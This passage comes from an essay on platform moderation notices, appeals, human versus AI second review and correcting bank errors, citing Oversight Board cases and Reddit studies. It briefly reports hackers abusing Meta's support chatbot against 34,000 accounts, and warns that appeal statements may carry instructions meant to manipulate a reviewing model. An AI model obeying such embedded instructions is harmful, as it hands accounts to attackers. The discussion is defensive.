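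The decision is still wrong, but now she can see the mistake. The platform missed the criticism in her second sentence, so her appeal only has to point to it.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) demonstrates the same thing with an invented decision record in which a system misapplied a rule. The record passed every automatic format check, but a reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would get a different result and know where to object.

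An account ban may rest on several posts, so the notice needs to include more explanation than a notice about a single post. The Oversight Board has set out principles for notices about account bans.

### What platforms tell the public database

The EU's public database of these statements, which leaves out personal data, listed more than 4.7 billion entries on 16 November 2026, according to Brandes. The entries are separate from the notices that users receive, so a vague entry doesn't prove that the user got a vague notice. For most outsiders, the entries are the only record of individual decisions.

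Many entries are very vague. Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, examined about 131 million early statements. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences in the field for the facts of the case, one for accounts and one for content. The one for content was "This content was determined to violate terms of use". Google Shopping used one template in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok used one in 98.5%, which said only that the decision followed its own investigations. AliExpress was more helpful, telling one seller, for instance, that the brand name on a product was wrong.

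Brandes looked at 25 recent statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". One of the few clear statements named the two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use. The sample is small and mostly from a single day, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. But the problem evidently extends beyond the big social networks.

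Kaushal and colleagues also found that 99.8% of statements relied on the platform's own terms instead of a law. Ranucci and colleagues treat this as a sign of catch-all reporting, which seems mistaken because a platform can explain a breach of its own rules precisely, and the database records the type of violation in a separate field.

Their criticism of that separate field is more convincing. One of its options is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", whose subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, but other options already include many of the same violations. A platform can therefore often choose between a specific label and a vague one that is equally true. Better forms might lead platforms to give better reasons even if they put in no more effort.

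Platforms also report automation inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' transparency reports and found that Facebook and Instagram had reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as not automated, although it had often acted almost instantly. If platforms' public descriptions of automation are this unreliable, users have reason to doubt the descriptions in the notices.

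The database is least useful for checking whether platforms treat similar cases alike. It leaves out the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to compare two similar ones. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, noted that platforms don't have to report the language of the content either. A researcher therefore can't use the database to find out whether a platform treats Hungarian jokes more harshly than German ones. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, used 3.52 billion statements to test which questions the database could answer, and concluded that the database falls short of its own objectives.

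Turner (2026) wrote in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had made its notices to users more specific when it removes content that a government has reported as illegal. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These figures measure how many users Meta informed, but it would also be useful to know how many of them understood the reason.

### Do explanations change what users do?

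Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where moderators often explain removals in public. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, took a sample of 32 million posts, sorted the removal explanations by topic, and used regression models to relate them to what users did next. Users who had received an explanation had lower odds of another removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

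For a companion study, *Understanding User Reactions to Content Removals on Reddit* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed users directly. Their program collected 10,000 recent posts, waited three hours so that moderators could act, and then messaged anyone whose post had been removed. They repeated this for a week and got 907 usable responses. Over a third of respondents didn't understand why their post had been removed. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair and to expect to post again. But only 8.2% of the people contacted responded, and 81% of the respondents were men.

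Neither study can show that the explanations caused the difference, because moderators choose who receives one. A moderator may write to a newcomer who forgot a tag and silently remove an obvious spammer's post. The newcomer will have fewer removals later than the spammer even if he never reads the message. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. A user whose removals fall may have learned the rule, started posting less, or worked out how to avoid detection.

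In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied comment removal on ChangeMyView, a debate subreddit. People who have just broken a rule may calm down by themselves, so the researchers looked at users who kept commenting before a moderator removed the offending comment. This separated the effect of the removal from the effect of having broken the rule. Removal reduced immediate rule-breaking, but they found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways. Moderators there may reply with the reason for a removal and how to appeal, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

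Two later studies had similar findings to the early ones. In *Balancing Acts*, Shan and Qiu followed about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits and found fewer violations and more upvotes after a removal. Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* that the effects were stronger when users received an explanation or guidelines. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), Jhaver, Rathi and Saha used 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits to study people who saw an explanation for somebody else's removal. These people became more active than similar users who had not seen one.

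Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, collected 11.8 million removal explanations that Reddit moderators posted between 2021 and 2025. They estimated how likely each user was to comply afterwards, meaning to keep posting without an unusual number of further removals. This probability was 0.078 higher after a message from a bot than after one from a shared moderator team account, and 0.045 higher than after one from a moderator's personal account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users take an impersonal message less personally.

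That may be right, but bots and people handle different cases. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as an account being too new to post, compared with 15% of those from personal accounts. The bots' advantage held within each type of violation, though they may still have handled the clearer cases of each type. Every removal in the data came with an explanation, so the study has no unexplained removals for comparison.

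Experiments avoid the selection problem by assigning explanations at random, and Zhou and colleagues cite two. In one, Gonçalves and colleagues (2023) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal different removal messages. Referring users to general guidelines made the decision seem less fair. Participants considered algorithmic moderation more transparent than human moderation, particularly when they got no explanation. In the other, Molina and Sundar (2022) found that 676 participants trusted AI moderation about as much as human moderation, and trusted it more if they could give the system feedback.

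These experiments measured attitudes. A persuasive explanation of a wrong decision could also raise trust, and might discourage a user from making a good appeal. A platform should therefore make sure its reasons are true before it tries to make them more convincing.

### Reasons written by language models

People also rationalise their decisions, so American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and are suspicious of reasons it supplies later. The problem is more basic with a language model, because it can write a fluent justification for either verdict. Given the bus post and the verdict "remove", it will explain that slurs cause harm, but if the verdict is "keep", it will explain that the author is condemning racism. The model generates an explanation that fits the text before it, which doesn't guarantee that the explanation accurately describes the calculation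 behind the verdict.

The gap between the stated reasons and the actual ones is even wider when a classifier removes the post and a language model only writes the notice, because that model had no part in the decision. Having one model reason before it gives a verdict helps somewhat, since the reasoning can then influence the verdict. But the verdict can still depend on things the model never mentions, such as the style and punctuation of the policy prompt, which changed some decisions in the test by Palla and colleagues. An explanation that discusses only the user's post would leave out that cause.

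There is little direct evidence yet on whether moderation explanations are faithful, meaning that they give the real cause of the decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* cites a 2025 study by Meguellati and colleagues in which models explaining toxic posts often cleaned up the language and left out the words that made the posts toxic. Those explanations were for training other classifiers, and careful prompting dealt with the problem. In a notice to a user, the same omission would leave the user reading about "offensive language" and guessing which word was meant.

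Ranucci and colleagues review work by other researchers who used models to match TikTok's vague public statements to clauses in its terms. These matches may well help a reader understand a rule, but they can't establish that TikTok applied the matched clause, since the model only finds the text that fits best.

Reading an explanation closely won't reveal whether it is true. Brandes took an accurate record of a split decision, rewrote the dissent as agreement, and found that the false version passed every check and read well. Detecting the change would require a separate log that the decision-maker did not write. With an AI system, reviewers can also test the explanation by running the decision again.

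### Testing a stated reason

One way to test a stated reason is to edit the post and see whether the decision changes. If the reason is true, changing only the feature it cites should normally change the decision. Going back to the original post and changing something the reason doesn't cite should leave the decision the same.

In the good notice, the platform gave two grounds for removing the bus post, the slur and the lack of any criticism of it. Suppose its engineers test them and get these invented results:

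| Version of the post | Probability of a violation |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.96 |
| Slur replaced with "liar" | 0.04 |
| Extra sentence calling the slur racist and disgusting | 0.95 |
| Criticism replaced with praise for the man | 0.97 |
| "Bus" changed to "train" | 0.96 |

As the notice implied, the slur clearly affected the score and the bus didn't. But the score is almost the same whether the author praises the man or condemns him at length. The software reacted to the word, and the claim that it had considered the exception is false. An accurate notice would read "our software cannot tell whether this exception applies", and when that is true, the platform should probably send the post to a person.

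The test needs some care:

- Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the engineers should first run the unchanged post several times. If 5% of those runs reverse the decision, a 5% reversal rate after an edit means nothing.
- A post may break a rule in two ways. If it contains a slur and a threat, deleting either one leaves a violation, and a true reason will appear to fail. The engineers then have to delete both as well as each one separately.
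- An edit can change more than intended. Replacing a slur with a milder insult also changes the tone, so it is better to try several replacements, chosen by someone who knows the language.
- The test must run on whatever made the decision. If a classifier removed the post, rerunning the model that wrote the notice is pointless.

Because one post can't show much about a whole system, a platform could sample 200 removals and publish how often each kind of edit changed the decision. If changing the cited feature reversed 85% of removals and changing an uncited one reversed 4%, the reasons would be mostly informative. If the figures were 30% and 25%, the reasons would explain little about the decisions. The most useful uncited features to change are those that should never affect the decision, such as the author's dialect.

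A decision can pass the test and still be wrong. A system may accurately report that it removed the bus post because of the slur, even though it misapplied the rule.

### Do detailed reasons help bad actors?

Platforms worry that detailed notices teach people to get around the rules. A scammer who learns which link triggered a removal will use another link, and someone who learns that one slur is on a list will misspell it.

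Much of the detail in the good notice is harmless, however, including the woman's own words, a published rule, her penalty and the way to appeal. The platform can withhold its detection signals, such as login patterns or links between accounts. It should also leave out the confidence score, because an attacker could edit a post repeatedly and watch the score until it fell below the threshold.

Determined evaders can learn a lot without a notice by posting variations from spare accounts and seeing which stay up. An ordinary user who has lost one post won't do that, so vague notices probably hurt honest users more than professional scammers.

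Explanations could still teach evasion in some cases. A count of removals may not distinguish a user who complies by dropping both the slur and the attack from one who evades the rule by dropping only the slur. Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations were associated with more repeat violations, especially after harmful or illegal content. This may only mean that moderators write more to the worst offenders, but it doesn't support the idea that a longer message is always better. The good notice is long because it contains several facts, and a platform could put the passage and the rule first and the rest behind a link.

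The objection is strongest for spam and scams, and the law already exempts platforms from giving reasons when they remove bulk deceptive commercial content. But platforms also remove innocent people's posts under these rules, as Facebook's reversals of cybersecurity removals show, and those people need to know what they are accused of. A platform could name the offending link and the rule in the notice but withhold the detection signals, and show them in confidence to an out-of-court dispute body. It should give the full reason for decisions about slurs, satire and nudity, because these often depend on context that only the author can supply.

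## What makes an appeal a real second review

A detailed notice is of little use to a banned user if nobody considers the objection it allows her to make. This problem recurs throughout the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board's first ruling on the closure of a whole account.

### The first ruling on an account ban

In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and a third called her a "whore". Meta also sent the Board two posts that weren't about her. One used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and the other called for the deportation of a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport.

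Meta can ban an account for reaching a strike threshold or for a single very serious violation, which the Board calls "one and done". This account was close to the threshold, but Meta banned it mainly for the threats. The Board agreed. It found the threats credible, saw no sign that they were figurative, and noted that the user had kept breaking the rules despite numerous strikes.

The Board was much less happy with the system as a whole. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but on Instagram a restriction only stops the user from broadcasting live. The next penalty is a permanent ban. Two of Meta's public pages also contradicted each other on whether a 30-day restriction on creating content follows five strikes or ten.

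Most of the more than 750 eligible public comments came from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban. Some could not appeal, and some had their appeals rejected within moments. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are.

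The Board responded with principles for the whole industry:

- Platforms should publish clear and complete rules on what leads to a ban.
- Banned users should get detailed reasons, including any role played by automation or a government request, and should be able to read them after losing the account.
- Platforms should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and people should review borderline cases first.
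- Platforms should publish figures on bans by rule, region and language.

The Board's central point about appeals is that a platform cannot expect a different result if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process" with the same inputs. Because the case was a pilot, none of this is a formal recommendation to Meta.

The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another account case on 2 December. The Instagram account had posted only a profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. The account's name contained a racial slur. Two users reported it, a human reviewer decided the picture broke the rules, and Meta disabled the account. The owner did not appeal. Meta itself referred both account cases to the Board, so the Board has not yet ruled on a case in which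 the user told it the ban was a mistake.

### Complaints about wrongful bans

In June 2025 Meta admitted it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. More than 500 users contacted the BBC, and Meta frequently reversed bans once the BBC asked about them, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) describes an Australian beautician who lost her business account after posting a video of herself with her daughter. She appealed within minutes, and Meta rejected the appeal. After ABC News contacted the company, it apologised and restored the account.

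*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises more cases, which The New York Times reported in July 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, lost accounts with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal after a week and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

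A Meta spokesman replied that the company's new AI tools make fewer mistakes than its staff, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about. That may be a fair defence of the new tools, but it doesn't explain why the users couldn't get the bans lifted through an ordinary appeal.

On 24 September 2026, Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault of Toronto, including a Facebook account she had held for 20 years. According to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), Meta's only explanation was that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She suspects an attempted hack because she found a record of suspicious logins from shortly before the ban. A chatbot told her that her request for a review had failed. SmarterArticles, citing CBC News, reports that Meta closed her case within minutes. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription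 that was supposed to include human support, but got another chatbot.

Meta did not directly answer The Canadian Press's questions but pointed to a blog post about account support, which included an update on its AI support assistant. Meta says the assistant can show users their appeal options and usually responds in under five seconds, but explaining appeal options is different from deciding an appeal. A caption with The Canadian Press story mentions another Toronto case, in which a man alleges that Meta closed his accounts because of his sexuality, which Meta denies.

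Nobody outside Meta knows whether Ault's ban was a mistake. But Meta had promised in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta decided Ault's appeal within minutes, so either someone reviewed her 20-year-old account in that time or the appeal never reached a person.

In several of these cases, a journalist's enquiry succeeded where the appeal had failed, by giving somebody at Meta a reason to look again and often new information. The threatened journalist in the Board's case similarly got her review by complaining to Meta employees she knew. Reporters tend to publish the cases they win, so these stories can't show how often bans are wrongful, but they suggest that Meta can correct such mistakes when it looks properly.

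### The value of a second opinion

Suppose two judges are each wrong in 9% of cases and make mistakes independently. Both are wrong in 0.09 × 0.09 of cases, or 0.81%. The second judge would lift 91 of every 100 wrongful bans made by the first.

A second judge who repeats 80% of the first judge's mistakes lifts only 20 of every 100 wrongful bans. This judge can still have an overall error rate of 9%, so a platform that checks only its reviewers' overall accuracy won't notice the problem.

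An independent judge also wrongly lifts 9% of justified bans. Suppose Meta had such a judge review 1,000 bans chosen at random, 90 of them wrongful. The judge would lift 82 of the wrongful bans but also 82 of the justified ones, so the total number of mistakes would still be 90.

Appeals work better than this because users with a good case are more likely to appeal. In the worked example on reversal rates, about 40% of the contested decisions were wrong. Out of 1,000 such appeals, the independent judge would lift 364 of the 400 wrongful bans and 54 of the 600 justified ones. That would cut the number of mistakes from 400 to 90, even though the second judge is no better than the first. The improvement comes from both the fresh judgment and the users' knowledge of whether they have a case.

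Real reviewers will do worse than 91 out of 100, because a case that misleads one judge is often hard for the next. A platform can measure how much worse by mixing bans it has already confirmed were wrongful into the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers lift.

### Where independence comes from

If a platform runs the same classifier again on the same post, it gets the same score and repeats any mistake. A language model may give a different answer the second time, but a user who wins that way wins by luck. A different model is more useful, provided it makes different mistakes, which is less likely if both models learned from the same reviewers' decisions. A human reviewer can also misread a post in the same way as the first reviewer or model, especially if both follow the same internal guidance.

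Even an independent reviewer can't catch some mistakes without new evidence. If a hacker posts child abuse material from a stolen account, any competent reviewer who sees only the post will uphold the ban, because the material does break the rules. To discover that the account's owner didn't post it, the reviewer needs login records, the history of password changes or a statement from the owner.

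Meta reported in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that the relative success rate of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. A user banned after a hack benefits only if whoever decides the appeal sees the same evidence of the hack that was used to recover the account.

A reviewer who sees the first verdict may simply follow it. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Content moderators usually have less training and less time per case, so there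 is little reason to expect them to resist bad suggestions better.

Alipour and colleagues found that Reddit moderators do overrule bots, but a count of disputes can't show how often moderators accepted a bot's mistake. Deference can make a good reviewer much less effective. Someone who would catch 91 of 100 wrongful bans alone would catch about 45 if they accepted half of the machine's decisions without checking.

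The simplest remedy is to hide the verdict and the confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a decision, as in the panel system by Koshy and colleagues. The reviewer can then look at the machine's reasons, which may point to something a person missed, and explain any change of mind. But a reviewer who handles only appeals against bans still knows the first verdict, so it would help to mix in accounts that the platform decided to keep.

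### What the user can add

At the Oversight Board's suggestion, Meta began letting people indicate in an appeal that their post condemned, mocked or raised awareness of hate speech. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and eight in ten of those appealing used the option, according to the Board. One in five of these users, more than a million people, said they had wanted to raise awareness, and one in three chose "it was a joke".

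These figures show that users want to explain themselves, but not how many got their posts back. Someone who meant the abuse can still tick "it was a joke", and if rule-breakers and innocent users choose it equally often, it doesn't help the reviewer judge who is telling the truth. The reason a user picks can still point the reviewer to the right exception. For example, if a user says they quoted a slur to condemn it, the reviewer can look for the sentence that does so.

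A fact that the platform can check is worth much more. Suppose 60% of wrongly banned users can point to a login from a new country just before the offending post, but only 2% of rightly banned users can. If 40% of all appeals are justified, the probability that an appeal with this evidence is justified is

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.02) = 95%

The rates are invented, but hacked accounts are such a common complaint that an appeal form should ask about them.

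Users also need to know what they are answering. The Board wants them to still see the platform's reasons, and any exceptions that might apply, while they write their appeal. Ault had no rule or post to respond to, so she could offer a theory about a hack but could only guess whether it was relevant.

### What Article 20 requires

EU law sets a minimum standard for internal appeals. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform to reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives it good enough grounds. The platform must send the user a reasoned decision and tell them about out-of-court dispute bodies and other forms of redress. It must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

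"Supervision" in Article 20 could mean that a qualified person considers each complaint, or that qualified staff oversee software that makes most of the decisions. The ban on purely automated decisions favours the stricter reading, because a person who never sees a complaint contributes nothing to the decision on it. But Article 20 sets no minimum time or procedure for review, so a platform whose reviewers confirm the software's decision after three seconds could claim to comply.

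European data protection regulators have interpreted a similar phrase in the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Their guidance requires meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. It doesn't govern Article 20, but it would be a sensible way to read it. The reviewer should at least see the post, the rule and the user's statement, and be free to disagree with the software. A few seconds may be enough to review another copy of a known beheading video, but not an account ban that rests on several posts and a possible hack. A regulator could also use the test with confirmed wrongful bans, since reviewers who miss nearly all of them are not really deciding the appeals.

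Article 20 doesn't help users in Canada. Even in the EU, a user who then takes an account suspension to an out-of-court body will usually get a default decision, because the platform doesn't give the body any content to review.

### Appeals by people who reported harm

People who reported content and disagree with the platform's response also have the right to complain under Article 20. Their complaint is that the platform missed a violation, and a weak second review is just as dangerous in these cases. If the first reviewer misses 100 threats and the second repeats 80% of those mistakes, 80 threats stay up.

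The journalist in the Board's case needed two reviews, even with contacts inside Meta. After the first, Meta removed the post calling her a "whore" and gave the account a strike. It identified the two posts with the bullseye only in the second review. The Board pointed out that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. It also argued that the delay was unfair to the man who made the threats, because faster penalties might have given him more chances to understand what he was doing wrong and stop.

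People who report threats often know things that a post doesn't show. The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence and had been stalking her offline. A platform should ask for such information when someone appeals the rejection of a report. It can't always share the answers with the accused, and the Board withheld details to protect the journalist. But the platform can still tell him which posts broke which rule, which is most of what he needs for an appeal.

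A platform also has to account for people who misuse reports to silence someone. Fifty complaints from members of one hostile group aren't independent judgments, so a reviewer should look at the evidence in them and ignore how many there are.

### Speed and care

Ault lost her appeal within minutes and Hanson lost hers after a week. In CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*, a Calgary DJ said Meta had promised him an answer within one or two days, but he was still waiting after about 130 days. A quick rejection suggests that nobody looked carefully at the appeal, but a long wait doesn't prove that it got a careful review.

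Careful review takes a lot of labour. If a person had spent five minutes on each of the seven million hate speech appeals in February 2024, that would have taken about 583,000 hours. At 140 hours a month, that is roughly 4,200 full-time reviewers for a single rule. At the same pace, the 2.25 million complaints about posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025 would have needed only about 220 full-time reviewers throughout those six months. Meta can therefore afford five minutes of human review per complaint in the EU, but doing the same worldwide would be much more expensive. If it has to ration human review, it should prioritise appeals against bans over appeals about single posts.

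Temporary measures can make waiting less harmful. A platform can hide a credible threat immediately and hear the author's objections afterwards. The Board suggested putting accounts in read-only mode as a penalty. The same mode would be useful during an appeal against a ban, because the user could still see her photos and contacts while a reviewer spent a week on the case. If a hacker might control the account, the platform would have to verify the owner before allowing this access. It should also keep the account's data until every appeal is over, so Meta's warning to Hanson that her information would "be permanently deleted" is worrying.

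### Could an AI be the second reviewer?

The Board wants platforms to use advances in AI to review appeals more accurately and consider what users write, but to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially for "one and done" bans. A good model that reads the user's statement without seeing the first verdict may well be more independent than a hurried person who sees the verdict first. When a person made the original decision, as with the Iron Guard profile, using a model for the appeal at least ensures that the same person doesn't decide both times.

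For account bans, an AI reviewer would be defensible under these conditions:

- It is a different model from the one that imposed the ban, and repeats few of its mistakes in tests on confirmed wrongful bans.
- It receives the user's statement and the account's security records, but not the first verdict.
- It can lift most bans by itself, but only a person can finally reject an appeal.
- A person decides either way when the ban concerns violent threats or child exploitation.
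- People regularly decide a random sample of its cases again, without seeing its answers.

In the example with 1,000 appeals, an independent AI with a 9% error rate would lift 418 bans and pass the other 582 appeals to people. The human workload would fall by about 42%, and most wrongly banned users would get a quick answer. People would still review the 36 wrongful bans the AI missed. But 54 of the bans the AI lifted would have been justified, which is tolerable for most spam but not for someone who threatens to shoot a journalist. Meta's models averaged 13% fewer mistakes than its staff, but that doesn't show how well they would do on appeals.

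An AI that can restore accounts is a target for hackers. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. A user's statement might contain instructions meant to manipulate the model, so the system has to treat it as a claim to check. A separate process should verify who owns an account before anyone gets it back.

A mistake about a single post does less harm, and outside the EU an AI could reasonably make the final decision in most appeals. The exception is an appeal that depends on what a rule should mean, such as whether a new kind of joke counts as an attack. A second model can offer another interpretation, but a person with authority over the rule has to decide which one applies.

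## Correcting the system after a successful appeal

When a user wins an appeal, the platform restores her post. But it may already have used the same wrong judgment to remove copies of the post, penalise accounts and train its software, and restoring the original post does not undo any of this.

### How one mistake spreads

If a reviewer adds a harmless image to a matching bank by mistake, the software can quickly remove every copy it finds, whoever posted it. Companies also pool their banks. The US digital-rights group CDT (2022) noted that Meta takes part in a shared database of hashes run by an industry forum against terrorism. A wrong entry there could affect users of several platforms.

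A wrongful strike can lead to further penalties later. Suppose a platform closes accounts at five strikes, and a user has one wrongful strike and four deserved ones. She loses her account, although she should have only four strikes. If she later wins an appeal against the wrongful strike, the platform has to recalculate her penalties from the corrected record, or she will stay banned.

Since early 2025, Meta has let users avoid a strike for a first, less serious violation by completing a short exercise about the rule. Nearly 3 million people started the exercise in three months and more than 80% finished it, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years. The exercise limits the harm from a wrongful strike, but Meta offers it as an alternative to appealing, so a user who broke no rule may take it and leave the wrong decision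 uncorrected. If 9% of those 3 million people had broken no rule, Meta could have missed up to 270,000 chances to learn of a mistake.

If a platform trains a classifier on past removals, a wrongly removed post becomes an example of a violation, and the classifier will tend to give similar posts higher scores. Staff can delete a bad bank entry in a moment, but to undo the effect of a bad label, they have to correct the label and retrain the classifier.

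### The Colombian police cartoon

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes Meta's removal of a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia had posted as a comment in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police, with three officers beating a person who lay bleeding on the ground, and the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Meta removed it 16 months after it was posted, when it had three views and no user had reported it.

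A reviewer had mistakenly put the image in a bank for criminal organisations. Meta said two reviewers had to agree before an image entered such a bank, so either both made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against violence and incitement. Meta later admitted both decisions were wrong.

Of the 215 other users who appealed against the removal of the same image, 210 (98%) won. Yet the image stayed in the bank, so their successful appeals did not correct the source of the mistake.

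The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta still hadn't reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. Meta restored the comment, reversed the remaining removals and canceled the resulting strikes and restrictions only after the Board selected the case.

Meta calculated for the Board how many copies it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of Meta's banks. If one in ten removals led to an appeal, as on Facebook in the EU in early 2025, Meta removed about 2,150 copies.

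### A repair procedure

The platform should first pause the bank entry. Meta can set a bank to scan old posts as well as new uploads, so a post it restores too early could disappear again in the next scan. It can then repair the damage in seven steps:

1. Restore the post and tell the user that the removal was a mistake.
2. Cancel the strike and recalculate every later penalty that depended on it.
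3. Find copies and near-copies, such as cropped or recoloured versions, including removed ones that nobody appealed. This works only if the platform has kept the removed posts.
4. Review them again. Software can restore plain copies in bulk, but a person should check any with new text, since someone may have posted the cartoon with a call to attack a police officer.
5. Correct the bank entry and the training labels.
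6. Add the case to a regression test, a set of past cases that every new version of the system has to get right before release.
7. Record the reason for the error.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong when there are many copies. Suppose a bank removes 1,000 copies of a harmless cartoon and 210 users win their appeals. If the platform corrects only those labels, its training data will contain 210 copies marked harmless and 790 marked as violations, and a classifier will probably learn to treat the cartoon as a violation. The platform should give all the copies one reviewed label and count them once.

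According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company's staff move harmless content into "ignore" banks, which stop the software from removing it again. This is sensible for a cartoon posted on its own, but an ignore bank could also protect a copy posted with a threat.

The regression test should include near-copies of the cartoon and some real emblems of criminal organisations. Without the emblems, a system that removed nothing would pass. The engineers should also keep the test cases out of the training data, because a model could otherwise pass by memorising them.

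The recorded reason determines what else needs fixing. A reviewer who made a mistake may need better training, a false match may call for a stricter matching threshold, and a disagreement about the rule may mean the rule should be clearer. Failed appeals can also reveal problems. When Meta upheld the cartoon's removal under a different rule, the change of rule was already a sign that the image might not belong in a bank for criminal organisations.

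### An alarm rule for bank entries

Suppose 40% of a platform's appeals normally succeed. The probability that five in a row succeed by chance is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. So if the first five appeals against a bank entry all succeed, the software should suspend the entry and send it to a person for review.

At the cartoon's 98% appeal success rate, the first five appeals would all succeed 89% of the time, so the rule would probably have stopped the removals after five appeals instead of 215. At one appeal for every ten removals, that would mean about 50 removals instead of more than 2,000. The suspension has to be automatic, because in the Colombian case the alert went out but the image stayed in the bank.

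The rule needs some adjustments in practice:

- The normal success rate varies by rule. On Facebook in the EU, 12% of complaints about hateful conduct removals led to a restoration, so even two successes in a row would happen by chance only 1.4% of the time. For cybersecurity the figure was 94%, so five in a row would happen 73% of the time and mean very little.
- Long records contain lucky runs. Among 215 appeals with a 40% success rate, there is a 74% chance of five successes in a row somewhere. After the first few appeals, the platform should look at the total instead. If 30 of 50 succeed, for example, the probability of a result at least that high is about 0.3%.
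- Near-copies should count together. If ten versions of an image have separate entries, each could collect four successful appeals without setting off the alarm.
- Some entries are too dangerous to suspend first. In a bank of child abuse images, the software should keep blocking the image while a specialist checks it immediately.

A large bank will also produce many false alarms. If 100,000 entries each receive five appeals, about 1,000 will trigger the rule by chance. That is a manageable number of reviews, but the false alarms are a good reason to suspend entries instead of deleting them.

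In its response to the Board, Meta described a similar tool, an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses a cluster of content after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Some teams already had it, and Meta expected more to adopt it. For some established banks, staff identified items with many appeals within 48 hours. Meta has not published the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how many wrongful removals it takes to trigger a pause.

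### The bug of late 2025

A software fault can cause thousands of unrelated mistakes at once. In late 2025, for example, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. When Meta disclosed the bug in March 2026, it did not say how long the bug had lasted, which rules it had affected or whether the company had restored the posts. Meta may have measured the bug's effect with its estimates of wrongful removals, which it uses partly to identify system changes that cause more mistakes.

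Appeals could have revealed a bug like this within hours. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts a day, 90,000 of them wrongly. As in the earlier example, 20% of wrongly treated users appeal and 3% of the others do, which makes 45,300 appeals a day. If a bug wrongly removes another 90,000 posts, the platform gets 63,300 appeals, 40% more than usual. The reversal rate would also rise, from 40% to 57%, but engineers could notice the extra appeals before reviewers decide any of them. If users appeal promptly, the hourly count rises from about 1,900 to 2,600, a far larger increase than random variation would explain.

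A random audit would be slower. If the platform rechecks 10,000 removals over a quarter, it checks about 110 a day. On the day of the bug, about 18 of those would be wrong instead of 10, which is easy to miss. Over the quarter, a one-day bug adds only about 1% to wrongful removals.

The platform also has to monitor each rule separately. If the bug affects only one rule, which accounts for 1% of removals, appeals under that rule still rise by 40%, but total appeals rise by just 0.4%.

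After engineers fix the bug, the platform should recheck everything the faulty version removed, because most of the affected users won't appeal. It can do this if its logs record which version of the software made each decision.

### From one ruling to a general change

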